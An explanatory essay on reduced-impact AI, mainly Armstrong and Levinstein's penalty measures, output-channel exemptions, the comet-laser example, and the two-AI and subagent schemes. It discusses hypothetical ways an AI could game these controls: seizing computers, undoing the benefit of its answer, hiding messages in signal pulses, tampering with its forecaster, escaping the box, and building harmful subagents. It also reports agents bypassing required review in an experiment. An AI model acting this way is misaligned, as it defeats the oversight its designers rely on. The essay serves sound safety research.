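The formula that Armstrong and Levinstein print could still miss this. It takes the largest gap in probability for any single cell, and each cell fixes the values of every variable at once. With only 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each as uncertain as a coin toss, every cell has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If an action foreseeably forced half of the variables to "no" and left the rest open, the most probable cell would still have a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so R would be practically zero despite the drastic change. Adding more variables, which should make the AI easier to restrain, makes the problem worse.

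The fault comes from taking the maximum over cells, and it is easy to fix. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had suggested adding up the gaps over all cells. Half that sum equals the largest gap for any event the variables can describe, including "more than 8,500 deaths". Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum. They also picture the variables as the walls of a box within which the AI must manoeuvre, which suggests they wanted the AI to respect each variable separately.

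A gap in probability still doesn't measure how bad an event is. An action with one chance in a thousand of killing everybody produces the same gap as one that makes rain in Dhaka a tenth of a percentage point more likely. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures accounts for severity by using many utility functions, each of which scores possible futures by some standard of how good they are. The AI calculates how much turning it on changes the expected value of each function, and R is the largest change. If one of these functions counts human lives, a small chance of killing everybody changes its expected value a lot. Chaotic effects still cancel, since the AI expects an unpredictable shift in the weather to save as many lives as it ends.

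In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion from 2019, one contributor fears that an AI that isn't penalized for butterfly effects might cause them on purpose. But the AI would have little to gain from an effect whose direction it couldn't predict. It would also be penalized for making a stable thing unpredictable. For example, if it knows that a dam will hold unless it interferes, and it interferes in a way that makes the dam equally likely to hold or fail, it raises the probability of a flood from almost 0 to 50 percent. The danger is greatest for harms that don't affect any listed variable. The AI in Yudkowsky's example could poison the city without penalty if nobody had thought to include deaths or anything that deaths affect.

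### A cleverer AI foresees more

R depends on what the AI can foresee, so it can rise as the AI becomes more intelligent, even if the AI's actions stay the same. Armstrong and Levinstein note in passing that the AI's limitations make their approach easier. When the AI has trouble predicting an event, its two probabilities are likely to be close together, which helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

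Without those limitations, the separation disappears. In the one-number world, an AI that knew x to 14 decimal places would have a forecast band narrower than the shift caused by the word YES. Its two forecasts would not overlap, so one word would produce the same gap as a wrecked city. In the XOR model, if an AI went from being 99 percent to 99.99 percent sure of each of the 1,000 other events, the sneeze would shift its forecast by 82 percentage points instead of 2 in a billion.

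Armstrong counts this as a safety feature, because an AI that foresees more consequences does less. That holds as long as doing nothing carries a low penalty, as it does when the baseline is the null action. But with the baseline that he and Levinstein chose, an AI that could trace the effects of its own circuits would foresee large differences even if it stayed silent, and the penalty would saturate again. Greater foresight would make such an AI more cautious up to a point, beyond which it could stop being cautious at all.

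Physics may stop this from happening with the weather. The equations of fluid motion are deterministic, but *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) suggests that nobody can predict the weather beyond a fixed time horizon, however small the initial uncertainty. If that is right, even a very intelligent AI with almost perfect measurements could not foresee what its waste heat would do to next year's storms. No such horizon is known for chains of effects like wedrifid's, which run through theorems, inventions and markets. A more intelligent AI would presumably foresee many more of these, so the foreseeable impact of its answers would keep growing while most of their effects on the weather stayed unpredictable.

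The AI could also lower its penalty by foreseeing less. R comes from the AI's own forecasts, and an AI that could alter its forecasting system might make it worse at noticing side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss this as an open problem. They argue that an AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to be committed too, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. They particularly warn against defining the forecast as the output of a certain physical device, since the AI could then tamper with the device.

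Designers could deliberately limit the AI's foresight. The contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* who worried about deliberate butterfly effects thought this was the easiest way to prevent them, though it would obviously make the AI less useful. They also noted that things people care about can be hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. An AI that couldn't trace the motion of air molecules might also fail to notice that it was gassing somebody.

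### The heat from the circuits

When the AI compares forecasts, the penalty leaves out chaotic effects regardless of their source. This matters for the exemption because the AI's message is only one of many sources. Transistors move electrons when they switch, and the processor warms the air, which a fan blows into the room. Yudkowsky named the transistors and the radiation from the circuitry in his exchange with Christiano. Another contributor to the 2019 discussion mentioned the computer's heat and the people who wait for a program to finish. Neither the heat nor the waiting passes through the output channel.

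Chaos gives a designer no reason to exempt the message in particular under either measure. With a state-difference measure and a world without the AI as the baseline, the heat alone eventually drives R to its maximum, so exempting the message doesn't change the penalty. A sealed box can hide from people whether the AI is on, but it has to release the heat sooner or later. If the measure compares forecasts instead, the chaotic effects of the message already count for almost nothing, so the designer doesn't need an exemption to remove them.

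This argument applies only partly when a null-action baseline is combined with a state-difference measure. The AI then runs in both worlds, so most of its heat cancels out and the message may be almost the only difference between them. In that case, chaos would be a reason to exempt the message. But the cancellation has to be nearly perfect. If writing an answer takes a thousandth of a second longer than sending a blank, or makes different transistors switch, the two worlds diverge anyway, and R saturates even without the message's effects.

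A message may also disturb people's lives sooner than heat does, since it makes somebody speak or stand up at once, while a little warm air may take weeks to change anybody's plans. This difference in speed disappears from any measure that covers a long enough period. It matters more that people understand the message. An answer makes particular decisions more likely, which is why people ask for it, whereas the AI can't predict how the heat will change the future.

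## Why would a useful answer be penalised even without chaos?

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the output because people notice when an AI has answered, and the AI can predict some of what they will do next. They don't give chaos as the reason. The sealed box hides whether the AI is running until a coherent message comes out. Everybody who sees the message then knows that the AI started. They report it, pass it on and comment on it, and the news might affect economic policy, philosophy and all later development of AI.

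*Reduced impact AI* had made the same point in 2013. An AI could have a massive effect just by existing and answering one question correctly, because people would rush to build more AIs. The post separates two effects of an output: what the message tells people, and the confirmation that the AI exists and works. A null-action baseline removes much of the confirmation effect, since the AI also runs in the comparison world and its owners know that it does. The effect of the message itself remains, because the comet coordinates save the planet whether the alternative is an empty message or no AI at all.

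The penalty in that post is an early form of the test for whether anybody could later detect that the AI had run, and it is especially large for a coherent message. It divides the probability of the future evidence if the AI ran by the probability of the same evidence if it didn't. If that evidence includes archives full of articles about the AI's answer, the second probability is close to zero, so the ratio is enormous.

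### Turning down μ

Weakening the penalty enough to allow a useful answer may also make the AI dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine builders who start with the penalty weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in small steps until the AI does something useful. They draw two dials. On the first, a wide safe zone separates "does nothing" from "dangerous", as people tend to expect. On the second, the safe zone is so narrow that the builders could take a million steps without any result, then skip over it on the next step and end up with a dangerous AI.

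The R of the answer itself determines which dial the builders have. Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of success if it answers straight away, so u is 0.9. If it first seizes every computer in the country to check its work, success is certain and u is 1. Assume the seizure has an R of 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities.

If the answer alone has an R of 0.1, it scores 0.9 − 0.1μ, while the seizure scores 1 − μ. The AI stays silent when μ is above 9, answers when μ is between about 0.11 and 9, and seizes the computers when μ is below that. The top of the safe range is 81 times the bottom, so builders who start with μ above 9 and repeatedly halve it will land in the safe range before μ is low enough for a seizure.

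Suppose now that the answer has an R of 0.95, because people will foreseeably do a great deal with it. It scores above zero only when μ is below about 0.95, but seizing the computers scores above zero as soon as μ drops below 1. The direct answer would beat the seizure only if μ were above 2, and there silence scores higher than both. No value of μ therefore gives a safe and useful result. As the builders lower μ, the AI goes straight from silence to seizing the computers, with no earlier sign that they have gone too far.

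The comet coordinates are an example, since their R is about as high as R can go. Armstrong and Levinstein think the central failure of tuning μ is that, in many cases, low impact may be incompatible with any success at the task. They consider this a bigger problem than the thin safe zone.

An unbounded penalty is even harder to weight. Arbital describes a proposed penalty written as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. Yudkowsky worried that the AI would put all its effort into making tiny chances of vast penalties even tinier. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion lowers the expected score by 1,000, while the task can add at most 1.

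### The least that a useful answer can cost

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures, the largest change in expected value across many utility functions, shows especially clearly why usefulness and low impact conflict. In its simplest form it is

R = max over u′ of |E(u′|X) − E(u′|¬X)|

Here E(u′|X) is the score the AI expects by the standard u′ if it starts, and E(u′|¬X) is the score it expects if it stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to represent more or less everything humans may care about, and suggest that a superintelligence could select it. They would add further functions to close loopholes nobody has thought of, and leave out functions that depend directly on whether the AI starts.

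A consequence follows that they don't state. The person asking the question is human, so a set that does its job includes her own utility function, v, or a close approximation. The largest item on a list is at least as large as any other item, so

R ≥ |E(v|X) − E(v|¬X)|

The right-hand side is the difference that the AI expects its running to make to her. If the AI affects her only by answering, this is the value of the answer to her. The AI can't get below this minimum by being more careful, because the minimum comes from the benefit she wanted. (Armstrong and Levinstein's full formula also takes the maximum over sets of facts that might be known besides X or ¬X. The empty set gives the version above, so the other sets can only raise R.)

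The minimum penalty is a problem mainly for important answers, which are the ones that would justify building a very powerful AI. If every function runs from 0 for the worst possible future to 1 for the best, learning that 97 is prime barely changes the asker's expected score, so the minimum penalty is negligible, whereas learning coordinates that save her planet changes her score enormously.

Suppose that u also measures the answer's value to the asker, V, on the same scale. The AI's score is then at most V − μV. If μ is 1 or more, no answer can score above zero, however valuable. If μ is below 1, the AI answers, but it can also change every other utility function by up to V without raising its penalty.

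The vertical bars in the formula make a gain count as much as a loss. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post that proposes a different measure, deliberately does the same. It starts from the idea that bad impact is a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals", then drops the word "bad" so that increases count too.

Even if a designer counts only losses, a useful answer can still be penalised, because one person's gain is often another's loss. If the AI recommends a share that is about to rise, whoever sells it to the asker loses the profit. A sufficiently varied set of functions may also include some that rank futures in nearly the opposite order to the asker's, and her gain would count as a loss under each of them. Adding more functions to close loopholes makes it more likely that the set includes some like these.

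### A side effect hidden by the answer

Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer is worth 10 to the asker whether or not the AI checks it first. The AI could answer straight away, with u at 0.9, or first take over a hospital's computers to check its work, which would raise u to 1. The takeover would lower the hospital's utility by 9.

The largest change is 10 with the takeover and 10 without it, so the takeover adds nothing to R. The AI gains 0.1 in u at no cost. Other ways of calculating R give different results:

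| How R is calculated | R, direct answer | R, with takeover | Values of μ at which the AI answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, answer counted | 10 | 10 | none |
| Sum of changes, answer counted | 10 | 19 | about 0.011 to 0.09 |
| Answer exempt | 0 | 9 | anything above about 0.011 |

If the changes are added up, the answer no longer masks the takeover. But μ still has to be below 0.09, or the AI won't answer. A μ that low also weakens the penalty on everything else, so the AI will accept any side effect smaller than about 1.1 in return for the extra 0.1 in u.

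If the answer is exempt, the builders can raise μ without stopping the AI from answering. With μ at 10, the AI would refuse the extra 0.1 if it came with a side effect larger than 0.01. A real answer would have other unavoidable effects, such as the electricity it uses, so μ would still have an upper limit, but that limit would depend on those small effects instead of on the value of the answer. This is a better argument for the exemption than chaos is, because it applies even when the AI can forecast perfectly.

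Arbital raises a similar concern about an AI that carries out one step in a plan to save the world from a later disaster. If the plan works, its consequences extend to many galaxies, and this intended result could "max out and blur" the impact measure.

### Giving the answer and undoing the benefit

If u rewards a correct answer and R penalizes what people do with it, the AI could stay silent or act recklessly, but it could also give the answer and then stop anybody from benefiting. In the comet story, it could send the right coordinates and break the laser. It would get the full reward for the task, and the planet would become uninhabitable, just as it would have without the AI. Breaking the laser is also a foreseeable change, but a much smaller one than the survival of everybody on Earth.

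Arbital calls such moves offsetting actions. In its examples, an AI that has cured cancer kills enough people to return the death rate to its previous level, and an AI that has painted all cars pink obscures people's vision so that they don't notice. It also raises the possibility that an AI might carry out a task in the way least likely to achieve the task's purpose. Raising μ gives the AI more to gain from cancelling the answer's benefit, at least until μ is so high that the AI prefers to stay silent. If the consequences of the answer don't count towards R, the AI has no reason to cancel them.

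### A penalty on harm in a recent experiment

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measured a related trade-off, between preventing harm and preserving help. Two language-model agents had separate programming tasks in a shared set of files, and one needed a change to a file that the other owned. The rules required it to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped responding, so the owner could either leave the first agent stuck or make the change without review. In the tasks used to test a penalty, the obvious change broke software belonging to teams that had no agent present, while a more careful change would have helped the first agent without breaking anything.

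The agents earned 10 points for every test their own work passed. Under the penalty, each also lost 10 points for every test the absent teams' software failed. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The share of tasks in which the owner did a favour also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the other agent's success rate fell by the same amount.

Each condition had 200 tasks, so these percentages correspond to 68 harmful favours out of 155 without the penalty and 34 out of 141 with it. Harmless favours rose from 87 to 107 with the penalty, so the agents mostly learned to help more carefully. However, Choudhury and colleagues describe one task in which the owner did a harmless favour without the penalty and none with it.

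The drop in favours could be due to chance. The test covered only 20 runs with one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and even in a larger set of 50 runs the model's favour rate was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The drop in harm is harder to attribute to chance, but it may not have come from the lost points alone, because the agents also saw a running record of the damage. When agents in another condition received detailed reports of what they had broken but lost no points, harm fell to 20.7 percent of favours and the favour rate rose to 87 percent.

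Choudhury and colleagues penalized only harm, which they could do because they had tests for what the absent teams' software was supposed to do. An impact penalty would also have applied to the agents' harmless favours, since the purpose of a favour is to change what the colleague's software does.

The designers of low-impact AI have no such tests for everything that people value. But Armstrong and Levinstein are much more confident that they can define what they want the AI to achieve, so they propose exempting that result from the penalty.

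## How is the output exempted, and what does the penalty still cover?

The simplest exemption would remove from the list every variable that the answer affects. But the comet coordinates affect nearly everything on Earth, so almost nothing would remain on the list and the AI could do as it liked. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the whole list and change the comparison. The same message now comes down the wire in both worlds, but only one world contains a running AI. If O is the message, the coarse-grained penalty becomes

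R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

Suppose people have a 99 percent chance of surviving if the laser crew receives the right coordinates, and almost no chance otherwise. Without O in the formula, starting the AI changes their chance of survival by nearly 99 percentage points. With O on both sides, the chance is 99 percent whether or not the AI started, so the difference is zero.

### The comet with and without the AI

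*Reduced impact AI* applies the same idea to a test of whether anyone could later detect that the AI had run. The AI works in a closed room, with tools it could use to leave. After an hour, the set-up overwrites the AI's mind and shakes the room vigorously, so an AI trying to leave no trace can succeed.

The slice of the future that the ideal reasoner examines, 50 years ahead, is a metre thick. Nothing can get past that date without crossing the slice, so a lasting effect has to pass through it. S stands for the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, slightly blurred. The AI can't do the reasoner's calculation itself, but it can estimate the result. If B is the background knowledge about the world before the AI started, the original penalty uses the ratio

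P(S|X, B) / P(S|¬X, B)

and the exemption changes it to

P(S|X, O, B) / P(S|¬X, O, B)

In the world on the top line, the AI starts and sends the coordinates, and the crew aims the laser and vaporises the comet. In the world on the bottom line, the AI stays off, but the same coordinates appear on the wire. The crew can't see into the room, so it does the same. Newspapers in both worlds report that an AI saved the planet, falsely in the second, and governments rush to build more AIs. These effects all follow from O, so they make both probabilities equally high and cancel out.

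Anything the AI does other than through its output happens only in the first world. If it sends the coordinates and then breaks the laser, the planet is ruined in that world and survives in the other, so the ratio is enormous. The exemption therefore removes the AI's reason to undo the benefit of its answer, and the AI is now penalized if it does so. It is also penalized for helping by other means. If the laser has a one in ten chance of failing and the AI gets out to repair it, the risk of a collision falls only in the first world.

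### A message typed by a gas

Something has to put the message on the wire when the AI is off. Otherwise P(O|¬X) would be zero, and a probability conditioned on both O and ¬X would be undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein add a device that sends a random message if the AI doesn't start. In *Reduced impact AI*, the device is a noisy gas attached to the output wire, and its random pressure changes type out a message.

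Suppose the coordinates take up 40 bits, with 20 bits for each of two angles. That is precise enough to pick out a target 6 kilometres across from a million kilometres away. There are 2⁴⁰ possible messages, so the gas has a chance of about 10⁻¹² of typing the right one. A tiny chance is enough here, as it is for ¬X itself.

Correct coordinates are still overwhelming evidence that the AI ran. If the AI nearly always gets them right and the archives still contain them 50 years later, the original ratio splits into two factors:

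P(S|X, B) / P(S|¬X, B) = [P(O|X, B) / P(O|¬X, B)] × [P(S|X, O, B) / P(S|¬X, O, B)]

The exemption drops the first factor, which is the evidence from the message, and keeps the second, which is the evidence from everything else.

If the AI sends the coordinates and then stops, the second factor stays close to 1. Suppose instead that the AI also leaves machinery behind, and that traces of it have a probability of 0.9 of showing up in the slice. Without the AI, the same traces would appear with a probability of only 0.001. If the traces are there, the second factor is 0.9/0.001, or 900.

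| What the AI does | Evidence from the message | Evidence from everything else | Ratio without the exemption | Ratio with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the coordinates and stops | about 10¹² | about 1 | about 10¹² | about 1 |
| Also leaves machinery behind | about 10¹² | 900 | about 10¹⁵ | 900 |

Without the exemption, even the harmless answer has a ratio of a trillion. With it, only the machinery raises the ratio.

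### The cosmic ray

The example assumes the AI is off in the comparison world, but anyone who knew the starting signal had failed and then saw perfect coordinates arrive would doubt this. A stray cosmic ray might have switched the AI on. That is unlikely, but it may be much more likely than a gas producing the right 40 bits.

Suppose the chance of such an accident is one in a billion. The accident is then about 1,100 times as likely as the gas typing the message, so an AI almost certainly wrote the message in the comparison world too. That AI would have left the same machinery behind, so the probability of the traces in the comparison world rises from 0.001 to about 0.899, and the ratio falls from 900 to about 1.001. The AI could therefore take over the planet at almost no extra penalty, because the AI in the comparison world would almost certainly have done the same.

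Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with pointing out this problem. Armstrong solved it by replacing O on the bottom line with Õ ("O tilde"), the same message typed by the gas and nothing else. This rules out the accidental twin and brings the ratio back to 900. Armstrong and Levinstein's later formulas have a plain O on both sides, so they work only if O is read in the same way when the AI is off.

The cosmic ray causes trouble because conditioning on a message changes what one should believe about its causes as well as its effects. An intervention avoids this by supposing that somebody sets the wire to O, which reveals nothing about what happened earlier. Statisticians call the effect of X on the future with O held fixed a controlled direct effect. Õ approximates such an intervention by naming a cause unrelated to the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that a causal comparison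 of X with ¬X might be better than a conditional one, but they use the conditional one for simplicity.

The later paper *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) defines an agent's objective so that it counts effects along some causal paths and ignores others. It credits Taylor (2016) with an earlier counterfactual rule for ignoring effects through certain channels.

### The complete formula

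In Armstrong's final version, the AI chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

E′(U|a) − λE′( P(Sᵃ|X, Oᵃ, B) / P(Sᵃ|¬X, Õᵃ, B) | a )

U is success at the task, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty, like μ in the later paper. The small a's show that both the message and the future depend on what the AI does. E′ is an average over what the AI, with its limited powers, thinks might happen. The AI looks for the action with the highest expected success minus a penalty for detectability. For a reasoner who already knows the message, seeing the future would multiply the odds that the AI sent it, rather than the gas typing it, by some factor. The penalty is λ times the average of that factor.

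When the future gives no further evidence either way, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is λ. Silence has the same penalty, so it gives the AI no advantage. Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of success if it answers straight away, and is certain of success if it first builds the machinery:

- Silence scores 0 − λ.
- A direct answer scores 0.9 − λ.
- An answer with machinery scores about 1 − 810λ. The ratio is 900 in the 90 percent of cases where the traces show up and about 0.1 in the rest, which averages 810.

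The direct answer scores higher than silence for any λ, and higher than the machinery if λ is above about 0.00012. A real answer would have a few other effects that the penalty still covers, so λ could not be unlimited, but the builders could set it high from the start.

That also helps with a worry raised by a commenter on *Reduced impact AI*. If builders keep lowering λ until the AI does something, the AI might refuse to act so that the next version gets a weaker penalty. The AI doesn't get that opportunity if builders have no need to lower λ.

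### Everything people learn has to come through the channel

The effects of the message cancel only if people learn nothing about the AI in any other way. Suppose a technician looks through a gap in the door. In one world she sees a machine at work, and in the other she sees a dead machine that has just sent perfect coordinates. What she tells people will differ greatly between the two worlds, so their futures will diverge. The AI would then have a reason to cover the gap, and perhaps to do something worse.

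Commenters had found this problem in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, which has no output channel. In its example, the AI builds a paperclip in a box, and a bomb then destroys everything inside. One commenter pointed out that news of the AI's success or failure could still get out and encourage more AI research, so the AI might disable the sensors to keep anyone from seeing its paperclip. Another suggested that it might carefully take over the universe to make sure nobody ever found out. Armstrong replied that he was assuming nobody observed the AI, and that getting useful work out of it would be the next step.

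If the AI has an output channel, designers can define its output, O, to include the news of its success. *Reduced impact AI* also considers adding a video feed of the AI at work, if filming it were safe, which Armstrong says it isn't. With good enough models of physics, even the optic nerve of a person watching the AI could be part of the output. The penalty would then cover only evidence of the AI beyond the feed and the answer. But each addition exempts more from the penalty, and an AI on camera could use the feed to send other messages, for example by holding up a sign.

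The same condition applies to any second AI that people build because the first one worked. If they know of the first AI's success only from O, they build the second in both worlds and its effects cancel out. But if they learn of it some other way, everything the second AI does could count toward the first AI's penalty.

What the penalty covers also depends on how finely the designers describe O. One commenter worried that the AI might hide an extra message in the width of the electrical pulses on the wire. If O means only the 40 bits, the gas could have typed them with ordinary pulses, so the penalty still covers the effects of the hidden message. But if O means the exact voltage at every moment, the hidden message is also exempt.

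Some work needs no exemption. For example, if a steady stream of paperclips passes through the room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add a few without leaving any evidence.

### What Armstrong and Levinstein claim for it

Armstrong describes the result as a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a reduced impact AI. His paper with Levinstein likewise claims only that the method keeps the AI from having an impact outside the content of O, not that it makes O safe. In a comment, Armstrong wrote that "the output channel is the only unsafe part of the system". If the coordinates would aim the laser at a city, the city burns in both worlds, so the penalty R stays at zero.

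The guarantee still covers escape, sabotage, stray radio signals and any machine the AI builds, including another AI. According to Naiff and Goel, an impact measure that stops an agent from increasing its own abilities may fail if the agent can create a second agent, because the measure doesn't count what the second agent can do. Armstrong's ratio avoids this problem because it counts traces in the world, regardless of which machine left them.

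A commenter asked why this design was needed when the AI could be sealed in a box with a single output wire. Others replied that a sealed computer still gives off sound and electromagnetic waves, and that a very capable AI might discover physics its builders don't know. A more intelligent AI is more likely to find a gap in a box, but if it wants to leave no trace, its intelligence also helps it close the gaps. Armstrong called his design "epistemic boxing", though he admitted that it was not yet very different from a well-made box.

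### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The AI has to identify X, the wire and the gas correctly in the physical world, and Armstrong agreed with a commenter that the method fails otherwise. The AI must also be willing to consider a world in which it never ran. One commenter imagined an AI that sees its own output, concludes that the gas typed that output, and decides that it must be some other AI, to which the penalty doesn't apply. Armstrong answered that he had already banned anthropic reasoning, in which an AI draws conclusions from the fact that it exists.

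People also have to behave sensibly in the comparison world. If they discovered that the starting signal had failed against odds of a million to one, they might decide that all their theories were wrong, or simply start the AI again. *humans get different counterfactuals* proposes sending the signal through an earlier barrier, Y, which blocks it 1 percent of the time. People can't tell which barrier blocked the signal, so they would assume it was Y, which is about 10,000 times as likely to be the cause. They could also plan for such a failure. The output channel makes the problem milder, since people who have just received good coordinates have little reason to suspect a failure.

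Long messages make the comparison world less plausible. The gas has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁴¹ of typing a particular message of 100 bytes. A commenter pointed out that the AI might find it more plausible that aliens had controlled the gas, or that the whole world was a simulation. Suppose the AI gives such an explanation a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. That is negligible compared with the gas's chance of typing a particular 40-bit message, but far greater than its chance of typing the 100-byte one. The AI would then be comparing its own world with one run by aliens, and nobody knows what it would count as low impact. Õ excludes this only if it means that nobody manipulated the gas, which the commenter didn't know how to define formally. The commenter also suggested asking for the answer one bit at a time.

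The slice must also be blurred enough that the ideal reasoner can't always tell that the AI ran, because otherwise the penalty is high whatever the AI does. But if it is blurred too much, the reasoner might miss something serious. Armstrong thought a wide range of blur would avoid both problems, because an hour's work in a closed room would be very hard to detect after 50 years, while people would have recorded a takeover and broadcast the news.

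Every running computer leaves some trace, if only a little radiation, so it is unclear how much evidence should count as negligible. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, ignored the output channel and described a standard he had developed with Yudkowsky. A second computer in a similar room runs a harmless program that calculates digits of e, and somebody then deletes the program. The AI has low impact if the ideal reasoner, sampling the future at random, needs as much data to reach odds of 90 to 1 on whether the AI ran as on whether the harmless program ran. An AI could cheat by taking over the universe and advertising everywhere that the harmless program had run, which would make the two equally easy to detect. Armstrong tentatively proposed counting only evidence for the program that isn't also evidence for the AI.

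The ratio can miss help from other AIs. Two AIs that never communicate might each do the other a favour because each expects the other to reason in the same way. The second AI can't tell whether the first one started, so it does its favour either way and the effect cancels out of the ratio. *Acausal trade barriers* proposes subtracting from an AI's score whatever it would expect to score if it had never started. In its example, one AI values paperclips and the other values staples. Each can make either ten of what the other values or one of what it values itself. If both make ten for the other, the paperclip AI gets ten paperclips, but it would have got them without ever starting, so its adjusted score is 0. If both work for themselves, each has an adjusted score of 1, so they have no reason to exchange favours. The method works in this perfectly symmetrical example, but commenters doubted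 that it would be enough in general.

Finally, the AI must not be able to clean up before the slice. A commenter suggested that it could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate all the art, buildings and people of the missing years, and overtake the light that had already left the solar system. He also liked the idea of a thicker slice, and suggested blurring the data less at greater distances from Earth. The commenter then suggested that the AI could use its message to hide its other actions, by sending coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. The cloud would hide the planet from the rest of the universe, and because it follows from O, it would exist in both worlds and add nothing to the penalty. Armstrong called this an interesting thought and said he would have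 to consider it further.

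## Can the output be limited instead of fully exempted?

Designers have looked for narrower alternatives to a full exemption that would allow the requested effect but still penalize unwanted ones, such as the cloud of comet dust.

### Exempting success instead of the message

If a gas types the message when the AI stays off, any coherent message is close to proof that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting something in the box that would produce a sensible message in the AI's place. It could be a chatbot, a weaker AI, a random selection of internet messages, or even a person, who would have to be about to die or "sworn to eternal silence". People then couldn't tell from a sensible message whether the AI had started.

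The content of the message still counts toward the penalty, though. The AI gets the lowest penalty by writing exactly what the stand-in would have written, so people get only a perfect imitation of a chatbot. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the news that the advice worked, rather than the content.

In their example, the owners want to get rich on the stock market. If they have multiplied their fortune by ten after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. Call this announcement A. The penalty becomes

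R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, A) − P(V_w|¬X, A)|

The owners are rich in both worlds, so their wealth adds nothing to R. But R still includes any effect that would not have accompanied a lucky tip from the stand-in. Suppose the AI's advice makes the owners rich and also persuades them to build it a robot body. Under a full exemption, the body adds nothing to R, because people who read the same words in the comparison world would build it too. If only A is exempt, the body does add to R, because people who got rich on the stand-in's tip would have had no reason to build one.

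Armstrong and Levinstein chose an announcement because it is easier to define for a machine than "getting rich". Telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, since the AI could forge it. They think the announcement is safe as a condition because it is a good sign of success in a world without the AI. If the AI forged the announcement and left its owners poor, the resulting world would differ from the comparison world, where people who make the announcement really are rich.

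Armstrong and Levinstein also want A to be reasonably likely without the AI. In a more exact version, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, or a random device picks one if the AI stays off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, so its probability with the AI off, P(A|¬X), is 1/1000. Such luck is unremarkable, and so is the world that follows from it. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes an outcome likely that people might have achieved without it.

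The pump works best when the AI is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose it recommends a stock that it gives a 30 percent chance of winning. In the world with the AI, A means that this stock won. In the world without it, A means only that the random pick won, and the chance that the winner was this particular stock is still 30 percent. Under a penalty that tracks share prices, the gap between the two worlds would therefore be 0.7, compared with 0.01 if the AI were 99 percent sure. The AI couldn't close the 0.7 gap by rigging the market, because the 30 percent comes from the world without the AI.

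The formula also leaves out every world in which the announcement never comes. If the tip fails, it counts nothing the AI did, unless the designers add a second comparison between worlds without A.

The comet is a harder case than the stock market because picking one stock in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, while the coordinates take 40. Random coordinates would hit the comet about once in a trillion tries, and a chatbot would hardly do better. The AI would have to model its behaviour on a world saved by an almost impossible fluke, which brings back the problem of aliens and simulations, so conditioning on success suits questions that somebody could plausibly have guessed right.

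### Half an answer from each of two AIs

For the laser, Armstrong and Levinstein divide the answer between two AIs. Event X starts Alice, who supplies the x-coordinate, and event Y starts Bob, who supplies the y-coordinate. Alice may be almost sure that Bob is running, but her score depends only on worlds in which he is off. In those worlds the y-coordinate is wrong and the laser misses, whatever she does. A correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing that her score measures, so she sends it. Bob reasons the same way, and since both are in fact running, the laser hits.

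With 20 bits for each coordinate, a random y-coordinate has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Alice's answer raises the planet's chance of survival from about 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁶, so her R is about a millionth. A single AI that sent both coordinates would have an R close to 1. If a correct coordinate is worth 1 to Alice, she will send it at any μ below about a million.

Nothing in this scheme is exempt, which is its main advantage over an output channel. If Alice escaped, or hid something dangerous in her coordinate, the effects would show up even with Bob off, and she would be penalized for them. But the scheme depends on Alice expecting the other coordinate to be wrong. If she gives people a 10 percent chance of getting the y-coordinate from somewhere else, her R rises to about 0.1.

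A less obvious weakness is that Alice has little reason to avoid harm that would take effect after the comet's impact, because the comet hits in the worlds she cares about, where Bob is off. For instance, she could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, and sell only to people who would not want their money back before the impact. If Bob were off, they would never find out that they had lost it. But Bob is on, so the planet survives and they discover the loss.

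Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she wrote, they can build a safe oracle that only does mathematics. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" x-coordinate could be dangerous because it might influence the world by some means nobody intended.

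Alice and Bob must also stay apart. If they are robots that can walk around, Alice may meet Bob and still have to act as though he were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that she would then come up with complicated explanations for what she sees, and they would no longer trust her to aim the laser.

### The subagent problem

Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting Alice write a subagent, a second program that does the work, so that the scheme can be used outside a sealed room. Alice would work out what low impact means when Bob is off, express it in rules such as "don't take over the world", and build those rules into the subagent. Her builders would then hope that the subagent follows the rules when Bob is on.

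Alice's score gives her no reason to make sure of that. A subagent that does nothing harmful if Bob is off but starts a nuclear war if he is on incurs no penalty for her. Since Bob is on, such a subagent would start the war, and Alice has no reason either to want this or to prevent it.

A person would dismiss such a rule as artificial, but it is hard to say formally why. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and found to be green, or if it is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but in a language that started from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would need the date instead.

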